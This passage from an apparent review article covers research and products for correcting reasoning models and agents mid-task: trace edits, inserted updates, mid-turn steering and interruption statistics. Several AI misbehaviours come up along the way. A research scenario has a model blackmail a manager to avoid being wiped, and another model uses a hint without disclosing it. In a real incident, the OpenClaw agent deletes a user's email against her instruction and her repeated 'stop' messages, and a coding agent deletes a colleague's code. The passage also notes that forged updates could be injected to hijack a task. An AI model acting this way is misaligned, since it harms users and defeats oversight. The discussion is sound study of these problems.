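Editing also helped other models, but by less. After one round, GPT-4o had solved 73.99% of the questions with edits and 69.97% with messages. Gemini 2.0 had solved 83.77% with edits and 77.24% with messages, and Claude 3.7 had solved 84.67% and 80.50%. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained only 1.2 points from editing on a different set of questions. These models were old when the paper appeared in 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current ones.

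The edit itself seems to account for only some of the benefit, based on tests in which the researchers removed parts of the system. They measured the *correction rate*, the share of attempts in which the model followed the guidance and got the targeted step right. It fell by 23.31% without the pruning, masking and other text processing, by 17.57% without the reprompter, and by 10.89% when the model was given three rounds of dialogue instead of an edited trace.

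For comparison, the correction rate in GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude was 11 to 13 points higher with editing than with messages. An unprocessed edit might therefore be no better than a message. *SafeWork-R1* also reports that direct editing had limited effect in preliminary experiments. It would be fairer to also clean up the user's follow-up message and send it with the question in a fresh prompt.

The reported saving of about 40% in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, has a similar weakness. Each round of the follow-up conversations included the full, uncompressed history, which made the round longer.

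Another test compared Deep Interaction with Interactive Reasoning, which guides the model step by step, and with two methods in which the model looks for its own mistakes. All four methods started at 81.6%.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Interaction | 91.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Interactive Reasoning | 90.5% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Self-Refine, no outside help | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
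| RCoT, no outside help | 85.2% | 85.8% | 86.3% | 87.3% |

The two methods with outside guidance nearly tied, and Interactive Reasoning was very slightly ahead in round four. Both did much better than the methods without outside guidance. Having someone point out the mistake seems to matter more than whether the correction is made as an edit.

### A corrector that has the answers

People made few of the corrections in these experiments. After testing 400 problems by hand, Zhou and colleagues built a program called QAgent, in which a language model compares each solution with a reference solution and writes feedback on it. QAgent's corrections are therefore simulated, and it has the answer when it makes them. In the published procedure, QAgent adds its feedback to the question. The procedure doesn't include how QAgent edits a reasoning trace, so it is unclear how it produced the edits in the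 main comparison.

The researchers compared QAgent with students on 200 of the hardest problems that the model had failed. With students' corrections, the model solved 10 problems within one round and 172 within four, compared with none and 150 with QAgent's. This suggests that QAgent doesn't exaggerate what capable students can achieve. The comparison doesn't show how well the method works for someone who uses the model because they can't solve the problem and has to find the mistake without a reference solution.

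Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. In another of the paper's examples, the model has to use a graph to decide which of two power sources has the higher internal resistance. It misreads which line is steeper and so picks the wrong source. The feedback includes a false rule that a steeper line means a lower resistance. When the model applies this rule, the error cancels out its misreading, and it arrives at the reference answer.

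That feedback came in a follow-up message, but the same thing can happen with edits. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit faithfully and then make up a justification for the result.

They also ran a small user study, in which editing took 28% less time per correction than dialogue and users rated editing higher. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or whether the finished solutions were correct.

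### Continuing from the corrected step

A model can continue from the corrected step instead of restarting, using the same prefix-constrained decoding as translation tools. This keeps the correction in the text and avoids regenerating the steps that were already right, but the model may still contradict the correction later.

Zhou and colleagues argue against feeding the trace back unedited, because the model may continue with the same mistakes. They prove that a model given its own unedited text will continue it with the same probabilities as before. Editing the text, however, can change those probabilities. Experiments are needed to find out how often a short correction is enough.

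In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this kind of continuation to produce training examples. They give a model an instruction about how to reason, such as reasoning in Chinese or using no commas, and let it write. An editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible to fix it. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until all of the reasoning follows the instruction.

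Training then minimises

−log P(correction | question and reasoning up to the mistake)

which makes the model more likely to write the correction at that point. Only the corrected words count towards this loss, and each correction averages fewer than two tokens. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's behaviour elsewhere. This is retraining rather than an intervention, and the editor was a combination of scripts and GPT-5 rather than a person.

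The table gives results for Qwen3-32B. The last column is accuracy on olympiad-level maths problems with no instruction about how to reason, which shows whether the training damaged other abilities.

| Training | Follows familiar instructions | Follows new kinds of instruction | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating whole traces that include the edits | 40.3% | 5% | 61% |
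| Imitating whole GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Rewarding or penalising whole traces | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits only, collected once | 87% | 68.4% | 57% |
| Edits only, collected throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Training on the edits alone worked far better than imitating the complete traces that contained them. It also harmed the model's maths much less than copying GPT-5 did. Collecting new edits throughout training gave the best results on familiar instructions, but a fixed set of edits transferred better to new instructions.

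Avoiding commas doesn't make an answer more accurate, so these results are weak evidence about repairing wrong reasoning. In a more relevant experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a response, check it against a requirement such as avoiding a certain word, and revise it if necessary. Success rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with one requirement of a kind used in training, but didn't improve on other kinds. The model flagged and revised only 18% of 631 faulty drafts, although 62% of those revisions succeeded. The model had more trouble noticing mistakes than fixing them, and a person could help by pointing them out.

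They name Intervention Training (InT) as the closest related method. InT does aim at right answers. It uses a reference solution to find the first wrong step, then trains the model on a single replacement for that step.

### Sentences the model did not write

A model that continues from an edited step may still give the same answer as before. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much inserted sentences change a model's decisions. In its main scenario, an AI system that handles company email learns that a manager is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model's reasoning ends in blackmail.

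The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning with sentences expressing doubt, an ethical concern or another option. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the point of interruption and chose one with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The sentences generated at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

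Sentences written by people changed the model's plan within the next 128 characters in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as the model's own sentences did (67.4%). The model must often have returned to its original plan later.

In maths problems, by contrast, the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences in its next lines, but 32.3% of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Also, the inserted sentences were remarks such as "But I'm not sure", which give a model nothing to calculate with. A user who changes 17 boxes to 12 supplies a fact, so the blackmail results don't show that factual corrections fail because a person wrote them.

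An interface could still use the difference by having the model generate several replacements for a wrong step and letting the user pick one. Translation tools already do this with menus of next words. This approach wouldn't help when the correction requires knowledge the model doesn't have.

Deleting a step can fail because the model writes it again. Macar and colleagues repeatedly removed sentences until the same content stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, while important planning sentences were harder to remove. Some reasoning also has no single wrong step to correct. In another experiment, a prompt mentioned that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers copied longer and longer portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model's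 chance of giving the wrong answer rose gradually, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

### When the answer ignores the edit

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one, a model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and adds up the points. If someone changes an item, there is exactly one grade that agrees with the new rubric. For a rubric m and a grade y, the researchers checked two conditions:

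before the edit: C(m) = y

after the edit: C(m′) = y′

Here C is the fixed rule, m′ is the edited rubric, and y′ is the model's new grade. The table shows how often two of the larger models met each condition on this task and three others.

| Task and what the researchers edited | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, after | Llama-3.1-70B, before | Llama-3.1-70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry, rubric items | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
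| Checking claims, answers to sub-questions | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking statements against a table, query | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Predicting a program's output, values in the trace | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

Qwen3-235B followed every change to the rubric about as well as it had followed its own version, but its answers usually didn't reflect changes to the program trace. It still had the program and could work out the output directly, but the chemistry grade is hard to guess without adding up the rubric items. An edit is therefore most likely to work when the model needs the intermediate result to reach its answer.

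Some edits corrected a wrong structure, and others deliberately introduced an error into a correct one. Models generally followed the harmful edits more often than the helpful ones. Part of the difference may be that helpful edits were possible only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder. Even so, seeing a system change its answer after a deliberate error doesn't show that it will follow corrections equally well.

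Instructing the models to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth didn't reliably help. On Qwen3-8B, the strongest instruction raised the share of cases that met both conditions from 52% to 63% for grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% for checking claims. Letting a tool apply the rule worked much better, because the model only had to pass the edited structure to the tool. In most tests, the gap between how often the model followed its own structure and how often it followed an edited one then fell below three percentage points. Using a tool works for rubrics and program traces, but most written reasoning has no fixed rule that turns it into an answer.

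In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found that edits had a much stronger effect on a simpler task. Their models followed chains of two to six facts about invented names, writing down each name before looking up the next. The researchers replaced one written name with another and let the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, Qwen3-4B then gave the final answer implied by the new name.

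Changing only the network's activations at that step, and leaving the text alone, produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. The rate for text edits was higher, which suggests that they somewhat overstate how much the model had relied on the step in its original reasoning. That higher rate matters more to someone who only wants to change the answer. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B responded to 67.6% of text edits.

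The two papers differ in method as well as task. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had the model continue from the edited step, while Somov and colleagues prompted it again with the edited structure. No experiment here separates the effect of continuing from the effect of the task. The 88.2% also comes entirely from replacing correct steps with wrong ones in solutions that had been correct, so it measures how often a model follows a false edit. Whether correct edits would repair wrong solutions as often is untested on this task.

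Users of many commercial models can't edit the reasoning, because the companies hide it or show only a summary. Editing the summary wouldn't change the reasoning. Somov and colleagues used openly available models because most closed models don't give researchers enough control over the reasoning for such experiments. Users of a closed model have to put their corrections in a message, either after the answer or, in some systems, while the model is still reasoning.

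## Giving a reasoning model new information while it thinks

Sometimes the mistake is in the user's question, not in the model's reasoning. A user may notice that they mistyped a number or left out a requirement only after the model has begun reasoning from the wrong input. They can stop the model and start again, or insert the correction and let it continue. They can seldom fix the finished answer by hand, because they usually don't know the right answer.

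Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how well models carry on after such a correction.

### A question that changes partway through

The test has two stages. Write q for the question, r for the reasoning, u for the update and a′ for the final answer:

1. From q, the model writes r up to a cut-off point X.
2. From q, the unfinished r and u, the model writes the rest of its reasoning and then a′.

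X is a fraction of the length of the uninterrupted reasoning. The researchers let the model finish, then cut its reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, inserted the update and had the model continue from there.

The update must change the right answer, or a model could succeed by ignoring it. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 alter the details of existing test problems, and the update restored the original details. For example, one original problem gives a triangle two sides of 8 units and asks for the greatest possible perimeter if the third side is a whole number. In the altered version, the two sides are 10 units long, the third must be a prime number, and the question asks for the least perimeter. The right answer is 22 before the update and 31 after it. The researchers checked every problem by hand and kept more than 80% of GPT-5's versions unchanged.

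The original problems are public, so models might have memorised their answers. When the researchers gave models the altered problems without the updates, they almost never produced the original answers. This confirms that the models needed the update, but a model could still recognise the original problem once the update restored it.

The maths problems came from GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a contest for strong American school students. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, all openly available and from 2025. Commercial services don't allow such insertions, so as a rough substitute the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its thinking as part of its answer. The same kinds of failure appeared, though the researchers warn that this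 test doesn't measure how the model normally reasons.

### Late updates and doubted updates

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late in the reasoning. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the cut-off in characters instead of percentages, and when they cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning only at the ends of paragraphs. Interrupting the model mid-thought therefore doesn't explain the drop.

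Wu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what they call *self-doubt*, in which the model questions the correction and continues with its first reading. In one programming problem, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. If y is 10 and there are three bands, the number of possible sets of scores falls from 11³ (1,331) to 10³ (1,000), so a program written for the old range would give wrong results.

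After the update, the model rereads the problem and notes the new range. It then notes that the original statement gave 0 to y, and weighs the two as if either could be right, even though it had been instructed at the start to expect updates from the user and use them.

When the update came 30% of the way through the reasoning, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors. It was more common in maths than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it. GPT-5 labelled the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 samples. But it labelled only failures, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often models express the same doubts and still answer correctly.

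One of the paper's examples seems to pair one problem with the reasoning for another. The printed problem is about colouring the corners of an octagon and has the answer 371, but the printed reasoning is about colouring the sides of squares in a grid. The model's output raises the possibility that the user made a mistake in the update, then gives the answer 82, which is right for the grid problem.

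### Why an old value can win

A model can also use outdated information without expressing doubt. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of new values for the same variable and then asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of that variable.

The model hadn't lost the new value. In a related test with conversations about people's preferences, a probe of the network's last layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% even when the model answered with an old one. The fault seems to lie in *attention*, the weights that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. In a simplified model with one layer, the current value's share of attention is

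e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sₒ)

where s is the current value's score, sₒ is the score of an old value, and the sum runs over all the old ones. Suppose the current value scores 2 and each old value scores 1.5. Against one old value, the current value gets 62% of the attention. Against three, it gets only 35%, although its own score is still the highest.

This may partly explain why late updates do more harm. A model that is 90% of the way through its reasoning may have written the old number dozens of times. Wu and colleagues didn't measure attention, so the connection is only a guess.

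Repeating the old value in the correction could make the model more likely to use it. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old preference closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text described that preference as out of date. GPT-4o never gave the old answer, wherever they placed the mention. The update in the band problem follows the new range with "not [0, y]", so the old range appears right where the model resumes. A user could leave out the old range, though it also identifies what has changed.

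Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors without retraining by shifting the model's attention towards the current value, at least when the question asked for that value directly. Much stronger models still fail when the updates are complicated. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Another nine of Opus's responses ran out of space. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the researchers supplied the final state.

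### A sentence that vouches for the update

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The program surrounds the update with a few sentences phrased as if the model had written them. The text introduces an update from the user, followed by the statement "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." It ends with a statement that the model will revise its reasoning.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, this eliminated the accuracy loss for the main models. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it helped, but accuracy remained below the uninterrupted level, and Qwen3 still performed poorly when programming problems were updated. A reworded version worked about equally well. Both versions contain an assurance that the update can be trusted and a commitment to use it, so the experiment can't show which matters. If the commitment is enough, a program could leave out the claim about verification.

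That would be preferable, because the claim is false. The model hasn't verified anything, and the program adds the same sentence to every update. If a genuine correction and a forged one have the same text in the same place, the model's output probabilities will be the same for both. Anyone who can get such text into the reasoning, for example through a document that the program pastes in, could change the task.

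*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought? (2026)* finds that written expressions of doubt help models recover after researchers insert errors or misleading text into their reasoning. The doubt that makes a model reject a user's correction can therefore also make it reject sabotage. Wu and colleagues tested only useful updates and left hostile ones to future work, so they don't show how much of this protection the remedy removes.

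A program outside the model has to check who sent an update. It can then put the update between markers reserved for that purpose, and strip those markers from web pages, files and anything else the model reads. The model would also need training to treat only text between the markers as an update. Even then, a genuine user can send a wrong correction.

### Continuing or starting again

A model that restarts uses the tokens it has already written plus those for a complete new attempt. If a problem normally takes 10,000 tokens and the update arrives after 9,000, the total is about 19,000. When GPT-OSS instead continued with the added sentences on programming problems, it never used more than 110% of its usual reasoning tokens, which would be 11,000 in this example. Its accuracy also stayed level however late the update came.

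The kind of update probably helped with the programming problems, because the researchers asked GPT-5 for minimal changes that kept the same solution method, such as a different array size or function name. Most of the earlier reasoning therefore stayed useful. For maths, they asked for at least four changed details where possible, and in the triangle problem almost none of the reasoning written before the update is useful afterwards.

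On most tests, continuing took fewer tokens than the researchers' estimate for restarting, but the saving is worth less if the answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, if restarting took 19,000 tokens and succeeded 80% of the time, while continuing took 11,000 and succeeded 50% of the time, restarting would take an average of 23,750 tokens per right answer and continuing would take 22,000. Most users would accept that difference to avoid the extra wrong answers. When the correction comes early, restarting wastes few tokens anyway, because the model has done little reasoning.

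In the main experiments, the researchers inserted the update directly into the model's unfinished reasoning. They also tried closing the reasoning, adding the update as a new message from the user and letting the model begin a new response. New messages did slightly worse than insertion with the vouching sentences, and clearly worse on AIME, but better than insertion without those sentences. So an ordinary message removes some of the problem without any false claim. It also labels the update as coming from the user, which plain text inside the reasoning doesn't.

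Some models handled the new message badly because of formatting problems. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning per response and often failed to open and close a second one correctly. Although the researchers accepted correct answers in the wrong format, accuracy for Qwen3 and Magistral stayed fairly low.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B kept their usual accuracy when given updates to the easier maths problems, while the small Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75%. On AIME, the larger models lost accuracy too, and the 32B model's reasoning length increased the most.

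### Asking a model to stop or hurry

Users may also interrupt because they want an answer sooner. When Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, accuracy was generally higher the later they did so. Stopping early on hard problems sometimes made the answer ten times longer, because the model continued reasoning in the answer or in the comments of the program it was writing. Asking models to hurry lowered accuracy by as much as 30% on hard problems, mostly because they stopped reasoning almost at once. GPT-OSS-20B did this on 30.5% of AIME problems when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, and on 4.6% when it came at 90%. In one case, it had correctly counted 115 ways to win a lottery prize, one of which won the grand prize, but after being told to hurry it gave the chance of the grand prize among winners as 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 115.

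### Training models to accept input

Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with penalties for self-doubt and the other failures. In *Beyond Model Scaling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had already trained a model to act on comments inserted into its reasoning. Their system, Think-with-Me, pauses whenever the model writes a word such as "wait", which often marks the start of a new round of checking. A person or a second language model then judges whether the reasoning so far is sound and complete. The system inserts this judgement between special markers, with advice to stop, continue or change direction, and the model resumes.

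During training, the model tries each problem several times with these pauses included. Each attempt earns

reward = correctness + format + length

and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. On the 2024 AIME problems, with room for about 8,000 tokens, Think-with-Me was 7.19% more accurate than QwQ-32B, a well-known reasoning model, and its reasoning was 81% shorter. The limited space favours a method that keeps reasoning short, so the gain in accuracy might shrink with more room.

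The researchers justify the method with a result from information theory:

H(T | C, F) ≤ H(T | C)

H is uncertainty, T is the right answer, C is the text so far and F is the feedback. The formula means that feedback can't increase uncertainty on average, but a particular comment may not help, and a false one can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. These comments also evaluate the reasoning without changing the question, so the result doesn't show that training would eliminate self-doubt about a changed question.

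*Speculative Interaction Agents (2026)* describes training that includes changes to the user's request. The training converts time into tokens, so that each update arrives after the model has written a realistic number of them. For instance, if the model writes 50 tokens a second, an update sent after four seconds arrives at the 200th token. Results from tools such as search arrive the same way, while the model is still working.

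### Changes during long tasks

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may work for hours, and its earlier actions have lasting effects. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents on 120 tasks in which something changes partway through. The change may be a new requirement, feedback from a user, a colleague's edit to the code or a tool that starts working differently. At nine points in each task, the researchers saved the agent's complete state and continued the run from there twice, once with the change and once without.

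| Agent | Success without a change | Success after a change | Share of successes without a change that survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 25.12% |

All 17 agents did worse after a change. These models are far more capable than the ones Wu and colleagues tested, so greater ability has not removed the problem. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, because after a change the agent also has to gather new evidence and preserve other people's valid work. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed all 39 original tests, but the agent had deleted a colleague's addition.

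The tasks most like a user's mid-course correction are those in which a hidden requirement emerges. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded both with and without this change in 16.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 14.9%. Thirteen other agents never succeeded in both conditions.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the agents by announcing the change, then letting them look up the current state of the work, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Together, the three steps raised the rate of success in both runs by 6 to 9 percentage points, but no agent's rate exceeded 17.54%. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five agents. This suggests a compromise between continuing and restarting, in which the agent keeps the files it has produced but drops the reasoning behind them. Allowing more tokens helped only up to about four times the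 usual budget.

Timing affected the strongest agents most. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both runs was 20 points lower when the change came at one of the last three positions than at one of the first three, but a few weaker agents did slightly better with late changes.

However, late corrections don't always do more harm than early ones. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that were using websites to carry out 165 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. The researchers designed the updates not to invalidate earlier progress, which may be why late ones didn't lower Opus's success rate.

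An agent also has to apply the correction to work it has already done. In one example, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, then adds that the journey starts from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed attempt, the agent may acknowledge the message but leaves the old starting point in the map's form and reports travel times for the wrong journey. In the successful attempt, it updates the starting point and has the map recalculate the route before answering.

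## Redirecting a deployed model or agent during its work

Developers use the term *mid-turn steering* for a correction that a user sends in a new message while the model is still working on its response. In an experiment, researchers choose exactly when the model receives an update, but in a commercial product the user's message goes first to the developer's program, which may hold it until the model reaches a suitable stopping point.

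OpenAI introduced steering in stages. In November 2025 it added an "Update" button to ChatGPT for GPT-5 Pro and deep research, two modes that can take minutes to answer. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* explains that before this, a user who had left out a detail had to stop the model, rewrite the question and run it again, which could use up one of a limited number of requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two further steps. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that users could steer while it worked. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking began to show a plan early in its response, so that users could change its direction before it had done most of the work.

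OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the version for outside developers to 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra. This version works with GPT-6 models but not earlier ones, and its documentation explains what happens between the user's message and the model's reaction.

### How a message reaches the model

In the main example in OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, an application asks GPT-6 Astra to draft a project plan for building a task-tracking app. While the model is working, the application adds a requirement that one developer must be able to finish the project in two weeks. The steps are:

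1. The application opens a connection that lets both sides send messages at any time, and requests the plan. OpenAI's server starts a response and gives it an ID.
2. The application sends the two-week limit, along with the ID of the response it should change.
3. The server replies that it has accepted the message. This means only that the message is in a queue.
4. The model finishes its current output item, such as a message or a request to use a tool. Any tools already running on OpenAI's side finish too.
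5. The first response ends. The server marks it as incomplete because of steering, or as completed if the model had finished anyway.
6. The server starts a new response that includes the two-week limit, and the model continues from the work it has already done.

Because of step 4, a model that has begun writing the plan as a single message may finish the draft before it receives the limit. Steering then differs from an ordinary follow-up message mainly in that the user can send it without waiting. The application has to ignore the first response and wait for the second, or it could show the user a plan written without the limit.

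The wait can be longer if the model needs something from the application. For example, if the first response ends with a request for the project's current status, the server holds the user's message until the application returns the status, then gives the model the message followed by the status. The server also holds messages while the model waits for someone to approve an action, so a user who sends a correction and then clicks "approve" may approve the uncorrected action.

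A message can also get lost, because the server keeps queued messages only while the connection lasts. The application therefore needs its own record of what it sent. After a disconnection, it has to check that record against the conversation before resending anything, or the model could receive the same correction twice.

Even a message that reaches the model may have no effect, since the reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested often doubted late corrections.

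### An email that leaves too early

According to OpenAI, steering doesn't rewrite text already sent to the application, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. Suppose a user who wants 12 boxes mistakenly asks an agent to order 17 from a supplier by email and then enter the order in a stock spreadsheet. The times below are invented, but the sequence of events follows OpenAI's rules.

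| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The user sends the request |
| 8 seconds | The model starts writing an instruction to send the email |
| 9 seconds | The user sends "12 boxes, not 17", and the server accepts the message |
| 10 seconds | The model finishes the instruction, and the correction waits for the result |
| 11 seconds | The application sends the email, ordering 17 boxes |
| 12 seconds | The application reports that the email has gone |
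| 13 seconds | A new response starts, and the model receives the correction |
| 20 seconds | The model enters 12 boxes in the spreadsheet |

The user sent the correction two seconds before the email left, but the supplier still received an order for 17 boxes. The correction is an intervention for the spreadsheet, because the model computes the entry from the new number, but it is a post-hoc correction for the email, regardless of its label in the interface. The model can write a second email, but it can't take back the first, and the supplier may already have packed the boxes.

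The application could have prevented this. It had the user's correction at nine seconds, and it sends the emails itself. It could have held the email and told the model that the email was unsent because the user had changed the order. The model would then have written a new instruction with the right number. This protection doesn't depend on how quickly the model receives the correction, but the developer has to build it.

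Another safeguard is to ask for approval before any irreversible action. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let some developers have a model approve or deny certain requests based on their risk and the conversation so far. An automatic check can catch an action that contradicts the user's instructions, but it is less likely to catch a mistyped 17, because the email matches what the user wrote. A person who has to approve the email gets another chance to notice the mistake.

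### Steering and queueing in other tools

Other developers offer much the same choice between changing the current turn and waiting for the next one. In an example from GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a user tells a programming agent to switch to a different login method while it is still rewriting the login code. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes how an application can redirect or interrupt a Claude agent. Each message has a field for the time the agent processed it, which stays empty while the message is queued, so an application can show users whether a correction is still waiting. An interrupted session keeps running until it reaches a safe boundary, according to *Managed Agents*, a set of notes for programmers who use Claude.

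The controls differ between tools, so it is easy to queue an urgent correction by mistake. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent, Enter sends a message into the current turn and Tab saves it for the next (Vaughan, 2026, *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI*). The code editor Cursor holds queued messages until the turn ends, and users press Cmd+Enter to send one at once, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*. In Replit, another programming tool, that shortcut does the opposite of the user's usual setting (Replit, *Message Queue*), so it queues the message for someone who normally sends messages into the current turn.

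A control's label can also mislead users about when a correction takes effect. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports expecting "Steer" to change the response in progress, but each message took effect only after the current turn had finished. This is one person's experience and the app may have changed since, but users can't easily tell whether a correction is slow to take effect or is queued for the next turn.

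### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and calendars, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her email. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

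Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she then shut down its processes by hand. One command referred to moving messages to the trash, so some may have been recoverable.

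Yue blamed the loss of her first instruction on *compaction*, in which a program shortens the earlier part of a conversation when the conversation grows too long for the model to handle. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened version left out the order to wait. Compaction could also remove a correction made mid-task, so an agent that follows the correction at first may stop following it later in a long job. Programs can guard against this by storing such instructions in a separate file that compaction doesn't touch.

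Compaction doesn't explain why the later messages failed, since she had only just sent them. OpenClaw may have queued them until the run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on. It isn't clear from either news report which happened. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a command, which suggests that it handled her longer messages as ordinary text. Soon afterwards, in version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop the agent. With that version, her message at 6:01 should have worked. The release notes don't list "Stop don't do anything", and a phrase still has to be the whole message to stop the agent.

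OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how the program currently handles messages sent while the agent is working. Suppose the agent has asked to delete three batches of email, and the user writes "keep those" during the first deletion. If the deletions run one after another, the first finishes, OpenClaw skips the other two, and the model then receives the message along with a note that those two didn't run. If the deletions run at the same time, all three go ahead. The first deletion also goes ahead if the message arrives just before it starts, because OpenClaw doesn't check for new messages at that point.

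Users can click "Send now" to interrupt some tools while they are running. They can also use a stop command, which ends the whole run and reports whether the stop succeeded. OpenClaw warns that asking an agent in ordinary words to stop doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. An agent that can delete or send things therefore needs a stop control that works without the model's cooperation, and users have to know about it before they need it.

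Steering can also let one person correct an agent that is working with another person's permissions. By default, if Bob sends a message while OpenClaw is working for Alice in a shared conversation, his message joins her run and the agent keeps her permissions. Bob can therefore influence actions he has no permission to take himself. Administrators can turn this off, so that his message waits for a separate run.

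### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Experienced users also let the agent work more freely. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may be longer too, leaving more time to interrupt (the median turn overall lasted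 about 45 seconds).

Many interruptions weren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases and changed the requirements in 5%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they give the agent new information in about three turns out of 100. The number could be higher, because the published reasons cover only about two-thirds of interruptions. A Claude model assigned the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them against the conversations.

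Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even so, if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster, so that many jobs have none and a few have several. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an agent that sends emails all day.

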